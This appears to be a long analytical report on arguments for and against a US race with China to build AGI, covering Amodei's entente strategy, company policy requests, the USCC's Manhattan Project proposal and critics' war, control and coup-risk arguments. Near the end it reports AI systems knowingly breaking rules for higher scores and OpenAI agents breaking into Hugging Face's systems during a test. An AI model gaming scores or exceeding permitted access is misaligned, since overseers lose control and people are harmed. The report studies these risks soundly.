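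The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety rules, replied the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called them insufficient. By October the group was blunter, complaining in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that Altman mainly wanted government money and had no concrete safety proposals. The complaint about safety is largely fair, because his security measures would protect AI systems from thieves but none of his four requests would directly limit what a company could build or release. The complaint about money is less exact, since he asked for the government's help with building and did not name a sum, though cheaper power would certainly save OpenAI money.

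### The entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about what could go well, such as curing most diseases within five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He prefers that term to AGI, which he finds imprecise, and uses it for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. So many copies would run at once that they would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026.

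He was less hopeful about politics. Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace, since it would be at least as useful for propaganda and surveillance. Democracies would have to bring about a good outcome on purpose. His best guess at how to do it was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. It has six steps:

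1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI, which depends above all on advanced chips.
2. Its members scale quickly, which means training larger systems with more computing power.
3. They block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. They use the resulting advantage to gain "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
5. They offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, in exchange for support for the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and like Aschenbrenner he compares it to Atoms for Peace.
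6. The coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

Amodei thought that even a temporary lead might be enough, because the coalition could turn it into a lasting one. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also hoped that AI would help people living under dictatorships. Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about how to break a dictator's hold on a population. Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI that had superhuman skill at this and that no government could block.

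That hope makes the sixth step harder. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but Amodei's strategy does not, and he wants the coalition's technology to gradually move other countries towards democracy. A government that faces a stronger army abroad, and opponents at home advised by an AI it cannot censor, could reasonably conclude that accepting the bargain would end its rule. Amodei's essay is much gentler in tone than Aschenbrenner's, but its terms are worse for the Chinese Communist Party. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy contrary to American security interests.

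The fifth step also conflicts with another part of the essay. Amodei writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones, and he hopes that about half of its health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Sharing new vaccines with everyone would leave the coalition with less to bargain with, but if it keeps them for its supporters, people will die because of their governments' foreign policy. The coalition could give medicine freely and attach conditions to everything else, but Amodei does not make that distinction.

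Amodei also changed his mind about how a short lead might become a lasting one. In 2024 he thought AI would probably help to build better AI, but less than many people imagined, so the coalition would have to work to stay ahead. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help, and that the leader might then gain a "runaway advantage". He also came to doubt that nuclear weapons would deter a country with powerful AI, though he was less sure of this than Aschenbrenner. Both changes make losing the lead look much more dangerous.

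A writer in the magazine Current Affairs objected that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while his own company supplies the US military. This is not quite fair to the 2026 essay, where Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the governments he fears most, after the Chinese Communist Party. He also wants an absolute ban on using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he lists AI companies, including his own, as a further danger. The objection applies better to the coalition, because Amodei does not explain who would decide whether a member still counted as a democracy, or what the others could do if the strongest member stopped being one.

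### How the three cases differ

| | Aschenbrenner | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | A joint venture of the leading companies and the government | Private American companies | Private companies that cooperate closely with democratic governments |
| Role of the state | Oversees the project, pays for much of it and guards its secrets | Helps with security and power supply, and sets export rules | Restricts chips, builds military superiority and leads a coalition |
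| Role of China | A rival that could catch up by building and stealing, and should get a deal once it has clearly lost | A rival that plans to lead by 2030 | The most dangerous rival, which the coalition should isolate until it stops competing |
| Place of safety | The main reason to want a lead of two years | Protection against theft, and perhaps a global body | Barely part of the 2024 strategy; by 2026, a major reason to want a lead |

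*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats all three men as supporters of a race. It defines racing as basing most of a country's AI decisions on the wish to reach AGI first, which implies avoiding rules that would slow its own developers. Amodei fits this definition least well. He wants regulation at home, and in the 2026 essay he describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully, an idea close to Aschenbrenner's healthy lead. But he also thinks stopping, or even slowing down substantially, is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on.

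### What the companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI used these claims to support two requests that had little to do with China.

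OpenAI wanted the government to protect the use of copyrighted work to train AI under fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It argued that Chinese companies probably had the same material already and would ignore American copyright, so a ban would handicap American companies and do little for authors. If only Chinese companies could use the data, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*, 2025).

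OpenAI is right that a rule binding only one side puts that side at a disadvantage. But without fair use, companies could still pay for the data. That would be expensive, and small companies might not be able to afford it, but it would not end the race. In its later account of the competition, Anthropic lists plentiful data among China's strengths and says Chinese companies are behind because they lack chips. If so, access to data is unlikely to decide who wins.

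OpenAI also asked for protection from state laws. State legislators had already proposed 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI suggested that companies which joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government should be exempt from state rules on the security of advanced models, such as California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans for the largest systems. It argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, drew attention to both requests. But this argument applies to nearly every rule, since anything that costs an American company money helps its foreign competitors a little. The more important question is how much delay a particular rule would cause, and writing a safety plan would probably cause very little.

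OpenAI also wanted to keep the three tiers of the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule but move more countries into the top one, where they could buy unlimited computing power. Those countries would commit to democratic principles, and Washington would seek to ban Chinese AI hardware, such as Huawei's chips, in those countries. OpenAI called the whole world apart from China and its few allies the "Total Addressable Market", a sales-planning term that treated Altman's coalition largely as a group of customers.

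Anthropic (2025) had sent its own proposals a week earlier, and they were much closer to the entente strategy. It wanted the government to:

- stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced for that market and that fell outside the existing controls;
- reduce the number of advanced chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, which was then about 1,700, worth some $40 million;
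- give the Commerce Department more money to catch smugglers;
- set security standards for AI data centres and test powerful models, foreign and American, for national security risks.

It added that companies should have to test their models if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks. But it also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, and asked the government to use AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video. That much federal use would make the government a very large customer for companies like Anthropic.

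Google's reply also reflected its own business. According to Just Security, Google, itself a cloud provider, wanted export rules to avoid "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. All three companies described the same Chinese threat but drew different conclusions about chips.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the company's most detailed version of the argument. It describes two futures for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, meaning systems on the level of Amodei's country of geniuses. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. Democracies set the rules for AI, most of the world uses American systems, and China has reason to cooperate on safety. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them in its army and economy faster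 than the United States does, and sells cheaper systems across much of the world.

Anthropic expects US policy to decide between them. Its main evidence is about computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total processing performance. It thinks Chinese companies have stayed close by using American chips, either smuggled in or housed in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and by copying American models through "distillation attacks", in which a company opens thousands of fake accounts, collects a model's answers and trains its own system on them. Anthropic therefore wants Congress and the administration to close the loopholes in the chip controls, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI.

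The company also argued on safety grounds, fearing that in a close race companies would release models without proper testing and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. It added that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese companies were more careless about misuse, but they do not show that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful. In September 2026, Amodei himself was calling for the industry to coordinate on its pace.

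Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead described a continuing contest for advantage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took a similar view in 2021. But Anthropic also wrote that 2026 might be the year America could break away, and that the chance to "lock in" a lead might soon pass. A lead that can be locked in is much like a finish line, so the change of wording matters less than it seems.

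The two scenarios also leave out some awkward possibilities. Washington might tighten the controls and China might catch up anyway with its own chips. Anthropic considers this unlikely because years of heavy Chinese spending have not closed the gap, and it may be right. Or the controls might work so well that Beijing sees American AI as a threat to its survival and takes greater risks in response. Anthropic treats a large lead as a deterrent and a source of bargaining power, but does not work through this second possibility.

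### Who gains from the argument

Critics suspect that AI companies talk about China because it helps them win policies that benefit them. Copyright is the clearest example, since a ruling in OpenAI's favour would spare it from paying for much of its training material. Protection from state laws would also save companies money, and government help with power plants would reduce every AI company's largest expense. Anthropic would also gain from its proposals on distillation, because Chinese companies that copy its models sell the results for less.

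The usual reply is that supporting export controls and security rules can hurt a company's sales. Export controls do hurt Nvidia, which loses Chinese customers when they tighten, but they hurt AI developers less. Anthropic buys chips and does not sell them to China, so the controls mostly hold back its competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Security rules are a better example, since developers would have to pay for stricter protection and might release products later.

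Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported regulation and export controls even when the government disagreed and people warned him that this could lead to unfavourable treatment. In the January 2026 essay he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. That same month, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such sales. Openly opposing an administration that buys AI and regulates the industry is a real risk for a company. But he also reported that Anthropic's value had risen more than sixfold during the year in which it took these positions, so they do not seem to have deterred investors.

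A company's requests are better evidence of sincerity when granting them would burden the company. Anthropic's support for compulsory testing and its calls for stricter security meet this standard, but OpenAI's requests on copyright and state laws do not. A self-interested argument can still be correct. The accuracy of Anthropic's estimate of how far Huawei is behind Nvidia does not depend on whether Anthropic stands to gain from it.

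## The commission's call for a Manhattan Project-like AGI program

Altman and Amodei wanted private companies to build AGI with some help from Washington. On 19 November 2024 the USCC asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. This was the first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report.

### What the commissioners asked for

The whole recommendation takes up fewer than 150 words. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. They then proposed two measures:

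- Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the money to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
- Congress would direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project had national priority.

Multiyear contracts matter because federal agencies usually depend on funding that Congress approves one year at a time. A company that has to build a data centre before it can deliver anything needs a customer that can commit for longer.

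The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did not suggest a budget for the AGI program, an agency to run it or a date by which it should succeed, and it left open who would own the finished system. It also did not mention safety or the theft of model weights, two of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a government project. In the same list of recommendations, the commission was much more specific about export controls. It asked for a task force with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security adviser, and for a rule requiring the Commerce Department to tell Congress about certain export licences within 30 days. A member of Congress could have turned those requests into a bill fairly quickly, but anyone who wanted to act on the AGI recommendation would have had to design the program first.

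### How a DX rating works

The Commerce Department runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that lets the US government move defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The rules implement part of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), an order can carry one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of any ordinary order, and a DX order goes ahead of both, a ranking also given in the federal procurement rules' *Priorities and Allocations*.

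Suppose a factory in Ohio can make ten large transformers by June. It has promised six to an electricity company and four to the Air Force, which placed a DO order. Then a DX order arrives for eight, also due in June. The factory has to accept it despite its existing commitments to lower-ranked customers. It sends eight transformers to the DX customer and two to the Air Force. The Air Force has to wait for its other two, and the electricity company has to wait for all six. If the DX order were due in December and the factory could make everything by then, nobody would have to wait, because a rating only displaces other orders as far as the delivery date requires. The factory cannot charge the DX customer more than it would for a comparable ordinary order. It also has to put the same rating on its own orders for steel and copper, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

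A DX rating does not provide funding. Under the commission's proposal, only the contracts in its other measure would have funded AI programs, although the trade publication MeriTalk reported that a DX rating would give them "top funding and resources".

Companies need written authorisation to rate their orders, even if their work appears to fall under a program the government has already approved, according to *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The authorised buyer then has to write the rating into each order. The commissioners' phrase about rating "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" therefore does not quite fit the system, which rates orders for particular programs and not types of goods. Someone would have had to decide which data centres belonged to the AGI program and which were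 ordinary business.

A DX rating would have affected the chip supply less than the term "national priority" suggests. Nvidia and AMD design most advanced AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. According to BIS, the rating system has no legal force outside the United States, even for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Nvidia would have had to serve the AGI program first from whatever chips it received, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan could have ignored the rating. The rating could therefore have moved chips from foreign buyers to American ones, or from one American company to another, without increasing production. That would help a government concentrate computing power in a single project of the kind Aschenbrenner expected, but would do much less to give the country more AI overall.

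Data centres are a better fit, because the rules bind every company located in the United States, including foreign-owned ones. An American factory making transformers, cooling equipment or generators would have had to put the program first. Electricity falls outside the Commerce Department's system because the president has delegated priorities for energy to the Department of Energy. A rating would not have sped up building permits either. Yet Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported for Reuters on the day of publication that Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, called energy infrastructure a significant bottleneck and suggested that the government could help by speeding up permits for data centres. The recommendation does not mention permits.

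The DX rating also loses its value if the government uses it widely. All DX orders rank equally, so if every large AI company had the rating, none would have priority over the others. Military programs with a DO rating would rank behind them.

### Where the idea came from

The commission put the recommendation at the head of its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which also covers quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. The chapter draws on a hearing the commission held on 1 February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published his essays. The AGI proposal does not seem to have come from that hearing. The witnesses cited in the chapter discuss subjects such as Chinese research spending, quantum sensors and the use of AI in online propaganda, and the pages on AI cite no witness in favour of an AGI program.

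Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, gave a simpler account of the proposal's origin in a February 2025 interview with Axios, describing what he had told his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". In the published excerpt, he did not say when this happened or where he had got the idea. This is one participant's memory, but it is first-hand, and nothing in the chapter conflicts with it. The proposal appears to have come from a member of the commission during its own discussions, some time before it finished work on the report in October 2024.

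All twelve commissioners approved the report's hundreds of pages in a single vote. This shows that none of them objected strongly enough to block the report, but it is weaker evidence that each of them thought the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### Kuiken and Schriver's defence

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair, gave the interview together. Asked what the project would involve, Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry.

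Private companies did build and run much of the Manhattan Project, as he says, but the government owned the plants, chose what they would make and was the only customer. The leading AI companies had other investors and customers, so the government would have had less control over the result than General Groves had in 1943, unless its contracts gave it more. Kuiken spoke of the US government having AGI, and the recommendation uses the word "acquiring", but nobody had drafted the contracts that would have determined whether the government got the system itself or only the right to use it.

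Kuiken's main argument was that the United States should act before it had proof of how far China had advanced. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any moment, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

This argument is hard to refute because it does not require any evidence that China was trying to build AGI. The release of DeepSeek's strong R1 model in January 2025 gave the argument some support, since the commission had cited people in the industry who thought Chinese companies were at least a year or two behind. Schriver told Axios that the timing was helpful, because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

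The weakness of this reasoning is that it would also justify a crash program in quantum computing, biotechnology or any other field where China might be hiding something. To choose among them, a government has to estimate how likely each surprise is and how much harm it would do. The Americans who started the atomic bomb program also feared a rival they could not see clearly, and they overestimated it. But they already had reason to think a bomb was possible, because the uranium atom had been split. Kuiken would need comparable evidence that a country could reach AGI if it spent enough, but he said only that everyone was heading that way.

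When Axios asked about the risk that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability." He added that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day, and that the country would have to confront risks along the way. His reply is about who should own a system that can be controlled. If nobody can control the system, it matters much less which country built it. Kuiken could have argued, and many people would agree, that somebody will build AGI anyway and that Americans are likely to be more careful. But then the recommendation should have included some requirement to be careful.

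Schriver was asked whether the government should do more to regulate AI if it was going to race. He thought the administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" and that rules might come as things developed. He would be more worried if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

### The evidence in the chapter

The term AGI does not appear in the chapter's 27 pages on AI. These pages cover AI in general, including chips, cloud computing, language models, data and military uses. The USCC concluded that the United States was ahead on most of these.

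| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American companies dominate the design of advanced chips | About five years behind the leaders in producing advanced logic chips in volume |
| Cloud computing | Three companies hold 67% of the world market | Three companies hold about 8% |
| Language models | In the lead, according to most experts | One to two years behind, by industry estimates from early 2024 |
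| Top 2% of AI researchers, by place of work in 2022 | 57% | 12% |

The commission expected the US lead in chips to last. It cited an estimate that Chinese state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a further $47.5 billion fund followed in May 2024. Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910B chip could reach up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 when training language models. But analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the chip improved on its predecessor by less than Huawei advertised and had fewer active cores, probably because the factory could not make enough good ones. The commission concluded that China on its own was "not likely to catch up at scale" with the technology it had. But it added that military uses would probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market needs,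 so China could be far behind in total and still have enough for its army.

OpenAI, Google and Meta were building systems with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Two China specialists quoted by the commission thought this scale was largely out of reach for Chinese companies. China aimed to raise its total computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips that they were not allowed to buy. The voice-recognition company iFlytek, on a US blacklist since 2019, was renting Nvidia's A100s, and a company in Australia had set up a cloud service with Nvidia's H100s partly to serve Chinese customers. The commission noted that no American law restricted this access as broadly as export controls restricted chip sales.

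There was less agreement about language models. More than a dozen industry insiders told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said two months later that they were at least two years behind. By June, though, some analysts thought that models from Baidu and Zhipu AI had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures, while OpenAI was preparing a better one. The commission thought that censorship might hold Chinese models back. Before releasing a chatbot, a company had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology or criticism of the Party.

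The chapter's account of where things stood in 2024 will probably reassure readers, but the trends it describes are its best support for the commission's anxiety. Between 2019 and 2022, the American share of the top 2% of AI researchers fell from 65% to 57%, while China's rose from less than 3% to 12%. For the top 20%, the gap narrowed from 48 percentage points to 14. Huawei also recovered in smartphones after losing access to Google's services in 2019, and by 2024 its own operating system ran on more than 900 million devices.

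Neither reading supports an AGI program. The commissioners wrote of "the race for superior AI across industries", which depends on combining chips, computing power, models and data. This is close to the 2021 view of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that AI was not a single breakthrough. The Chinese aims that the chapter describes are also broad. The government wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, use it throughout the economy and stop depending on foreign technology. The army was buying AI mostly for drones, surveillance and maintenance, according to a study of 119 contracts from 2020. All of this gives the United States good reason to compete, but the commissioners do not explain why competing requires a crash program for one very advanced capability.

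The chapter comes closest to such an argument in its opening, which claims that leading in technologies with a first-mover advantage will "tip the balance of power". The commissioners did not explain why AGI would have that advantage. Aschenbrenner had at least tried to, with his account of automated research and the Gulf War.

The recommendation also poorly matches the weaknesses the commission found. The commission's clearest worries were that Chinese companies rented American chips abroad and built their models on freely downloadable American models. A government AGI program would fix neither problem. It might help with power supplies and data centres, which the chapter says federal officials were already discussing with American AI companies, but the commission did not show that a lack of public money was holding those companies back.

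### Lovely's objections

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the report the day it came out, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He was responding partly to Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the US military. Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". Lovely found nothing to support Helberg's claim about the race in the report, whose few references to AGI were all in the passages recommending that the United States build it.

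This is true of the pages on AI, where one would expect the evidence to be. Lovely asked why, if Helberg had good evidence, it was not in the report. It may have been secret, since the commissioners had classified briefings from the intelligence agencies and could put what they learned in a classified annex. Kuiken's defence makes this less likely, though, because someone who had seen proof of a Chinese AGI program would have little need to argue that the United States should act before the intelligence agencies found one.

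Lovely did not rule out that China was rushing to build AGI. He later suggested that the commission's failure to find evidence of this was fairly convincing evidence that it was not happening. That would follow if the commission had searched seriously, but the chapter is a survey of four technologies and shows no sign of such a search. The chapter does show that Helberg's claim was unsupported, though the claim could still have been true.

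Lovely's second complaint was that the definition of AGI is inconsistent, since a system that is "as good as" people is much easier to build than one that beats the best of them at everything. The two standards do not strictly contradict each other, because anything that meets the harder one also meets the easier one. But this makes the easier one redundant, and a program that had to satisfy the whole definition could fail because one violinist or mathematician was still better than the machine. MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the definition as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. Lovely's quotation and the commission's published files have "surpass", so an early copy probably had the wrong word.

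He also listed technical errors, and most of them are there:

- The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. ChatGPT is a product, and it first ran on a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely counted several uses in the report, but the pages on AI have only one.
- OpenAI appears as "a closed model", although it is a company.
- According to one sentence, generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code", which makes no sense. A footnote nine pages later explains generative AI correctly.
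- The commission compares Chinese models with "ChatGPT and GPT-4" as if they were the same kind of thing. This is a weaker complaint, because many people at the time used the name ChatGPT for the model behind it, and the comparison came from Baidu.

The report also contains errors that Lovely did not mention. For example, its passage on cloud computing gives the total of 33, 28 and 22 clusters of data centres as 81, when it should be 83. Lovely himself was wrong to write that the whole report has 344 endnotes, since the technology chapter alone has more than 400.

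One reader, who shared Lovely's worry about a race, replied that the errors were irrelevant because people can get a chatbot's name wrong and still see that AGI would change the balance of power. The reader added that many experts who know the names expected AGI soon. Lovely answered that a commission whose first recommendation was a militarised AI race should have had its draft read by someone who knew that ChatGPT-3 did not exist.

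The commission's errors about the names of OpenAI's products have no bearing on whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and the commissioners probably knew far more about China than about software. But their recommendation also depends on technical judgements. Congress would have been paying companies to reach a defined capability, on the assumption that a large budget would get them there quickly. The commissioners gave no reason to think that this was possible, and their errors are a good reason not to take their word for it.

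## The case that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the commissioners disagreed about who should build AGI, but they all thought the United States would be safer if it built AGI first. Some of their critics accept that superintelligence could decide the balance of power but think racing to build it is a mistake. Not all of these critics oppose competing with China. One of them, Eric Schmidt, chaired an earlier commission that told Congress in 2021 that the United States had to win the AI competition.

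Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the argument most systematically in *The Manhattan Trap*. They borrow two premises from supporters of a race. One is that the first country to build superintelligence gains a military advantage large enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either premise. They argue that anyone who believes both should expect a race to bring war, a system that nobody controls, or the end of democracy in the country that wins.

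### The danger of war

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive a first strike, because a country that is sure it can retaliate has no need to fire early. Chinese strategists also treat mutual vulnerability as the basis of stability. A superintelligence that could find submarines and stop missiles would end that vulnerability for the country that owned it. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect China to see an American project as a threat to its existence. They also point out that Amodei had publicly hoped for an "eternal 1991".

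They think Chinese leaders might gamble that a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a small nuclear weapon could destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead without starting a full-scale war. They do not expect an all-out nuclear attack, which would be suicidal. If Chinese spies can copy American work, as Soviet spies did during the Manhattan Project, the United States pays for the race without gaining a lead. Better security would not solve the problem, because it would leave force as Beijing's only way to remove that lead.

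Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, and think none of them helps the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project this large would show up in its electricity use, its building sites and the movements of well-known researchers.
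- China might be close enough behind to think it could win. But then the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

The weakest of these answers is the one about China not understanding the stakes. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to recognise them later, and a government that expects this has a reason to build a lead first. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the American project would itself alert Beijing. It probably would, but by then the United States might already be too far ahead to catch, or its data centres too well protected to destroy.

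It is also unclear whether China would attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share the worry about war but give several reasons to doubt that an attack would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a well-defended project. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would risk nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

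Officials' disbelief in superintelligence helps supporters of a race less than it seems to, because a government that finds the technology too far-fetched to fight over is also unlikely to spend trillions of dollars on it. The plan to race works best if the US government believes in superintelligence and the Chinese government does not, and if that remains true until the United States has won.

### Losing control of the winning system

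Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a superintelligence would be both more harmful and more likely if the premises behind the race are true. They take no position on how likely it is overall. The harm would be greater because a system able to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. Loss of control would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires very fast progress, since other countries would keep up or interfere in time if AI improved gradually. With very fast progress, a method that controls one generation of systems may fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find another.

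Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in more detail why speed hurts safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI is the best available for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it or use it in their work. Testing also loses much of its value, because a country that is afraid of losing may not let a company stop when it finds a system dangerous. Aschenbrenner raised the same problem with his example of the postponed training run.

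Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss a good argument for speed. Slowing AI down could slow safety work too, because safety researchers learn most from advanced systems and future systems may do much of the research themselves. But a slower developer eventually gets the same systems and has longer to work with each one. The argument is stronger against a complete halt, which would leave researchers with only older models to study.

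Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, went much further. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, published the day after the USCC's report, Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race a "suicide race". He reasoned that a system that could outthink people would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself too fast for anyone to manage. He called the contest a "hopium war" driven by a false hope of control, and wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, medicine and defence instead. He had made much the same objection to Amodei's coalition strategy a month earlier. If he is right, it hardly matters which country wins or what it plans to do afterwards.

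Tegmark is too certain that a superintelligence could not be controlled. He wrote that leading experts agree that there is no way to predict or control such a system, and that losing control is "almost inevitable". In 2024 nobody had shown how to control a superintelligence, but experts disagreed about whether anyone would. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which is frightening but not a consensus. Tegmark also accused the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. They did not discuss control at all, which is a serious omission but not fraud.

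Some of the evidence since then supports his concern. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a higher score, citing an investigation by the testing organisation METR. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about a week later and moved to contain them. This shows that a leading company could lose control of its systems for days. It is weaker evidence about a system much cleverer than its overseers, although such a system would presumably be harder to catch.

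Supporters of a US lead have a strong reply to Tegmark. US restraint will not protect Americans if China builds an uncontrollable system. And if control is difficult but possible, it matters who tries first and how careful they are. Tegmark can answer that Chinese leaders don't want to lose control any more than American leaders do, but that will hold them back only if they think losing control is likely.

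Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would meet this concern by giving the United States time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues think this assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence, and then either accept an American safety regime or lose a war without doing unacceptable damage to the United States. The American government would also have to care about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Supporters can fairly say that a country with a lead is at least able to slow down, but this is a stronger reason to want a lead that already exists than to speed up to get one.

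### Power at home

The usual reason for wanting an American victory is that a Chinese one would spread authoritarian rule. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stays a democracy, but they doubt that it would. The few people who controlled a superintelligence, whether in a company or a government agency, would have the same advantage over the American army, Congress and courts as over a foreign enemy, so a coup would be far easier. Racing makes this worse because it favours speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public debate about who should hold this power.

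In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version for general readers, Katzke and Futerman (2025) ask how Congress could oversee an agency with a superintelligent system, or how a court could enforce a ruling against that agency. Aschenbrenner had proposed AI that follows the constitution. Katzke and Futerman want something similar, a system whose principles override its operators' orders, but doubt that anyone could design one properly during a race.

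A supporter of racing can accept all this and still prefer an American victory. Democracy might not survive an American superintelligence, but a Chinese one would start under a one-party state. The comparison is fair, and Katzke and Futerman do not really dispute it. Their argument shows that an American victory is worth less than it seems, but not that it is worse than a Chinese one, so the case for restraint depends on whether both countries can hold back.

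### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theorists use two simple models for choices like this one. In both, two players each choose whether to race or hold back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Trust does not help, because a country that is sure its rival will hold back can race and win easily.

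In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back together than win alone. A country that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, but one that expects its rival to race will race too. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which either both countries race or both hold back, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

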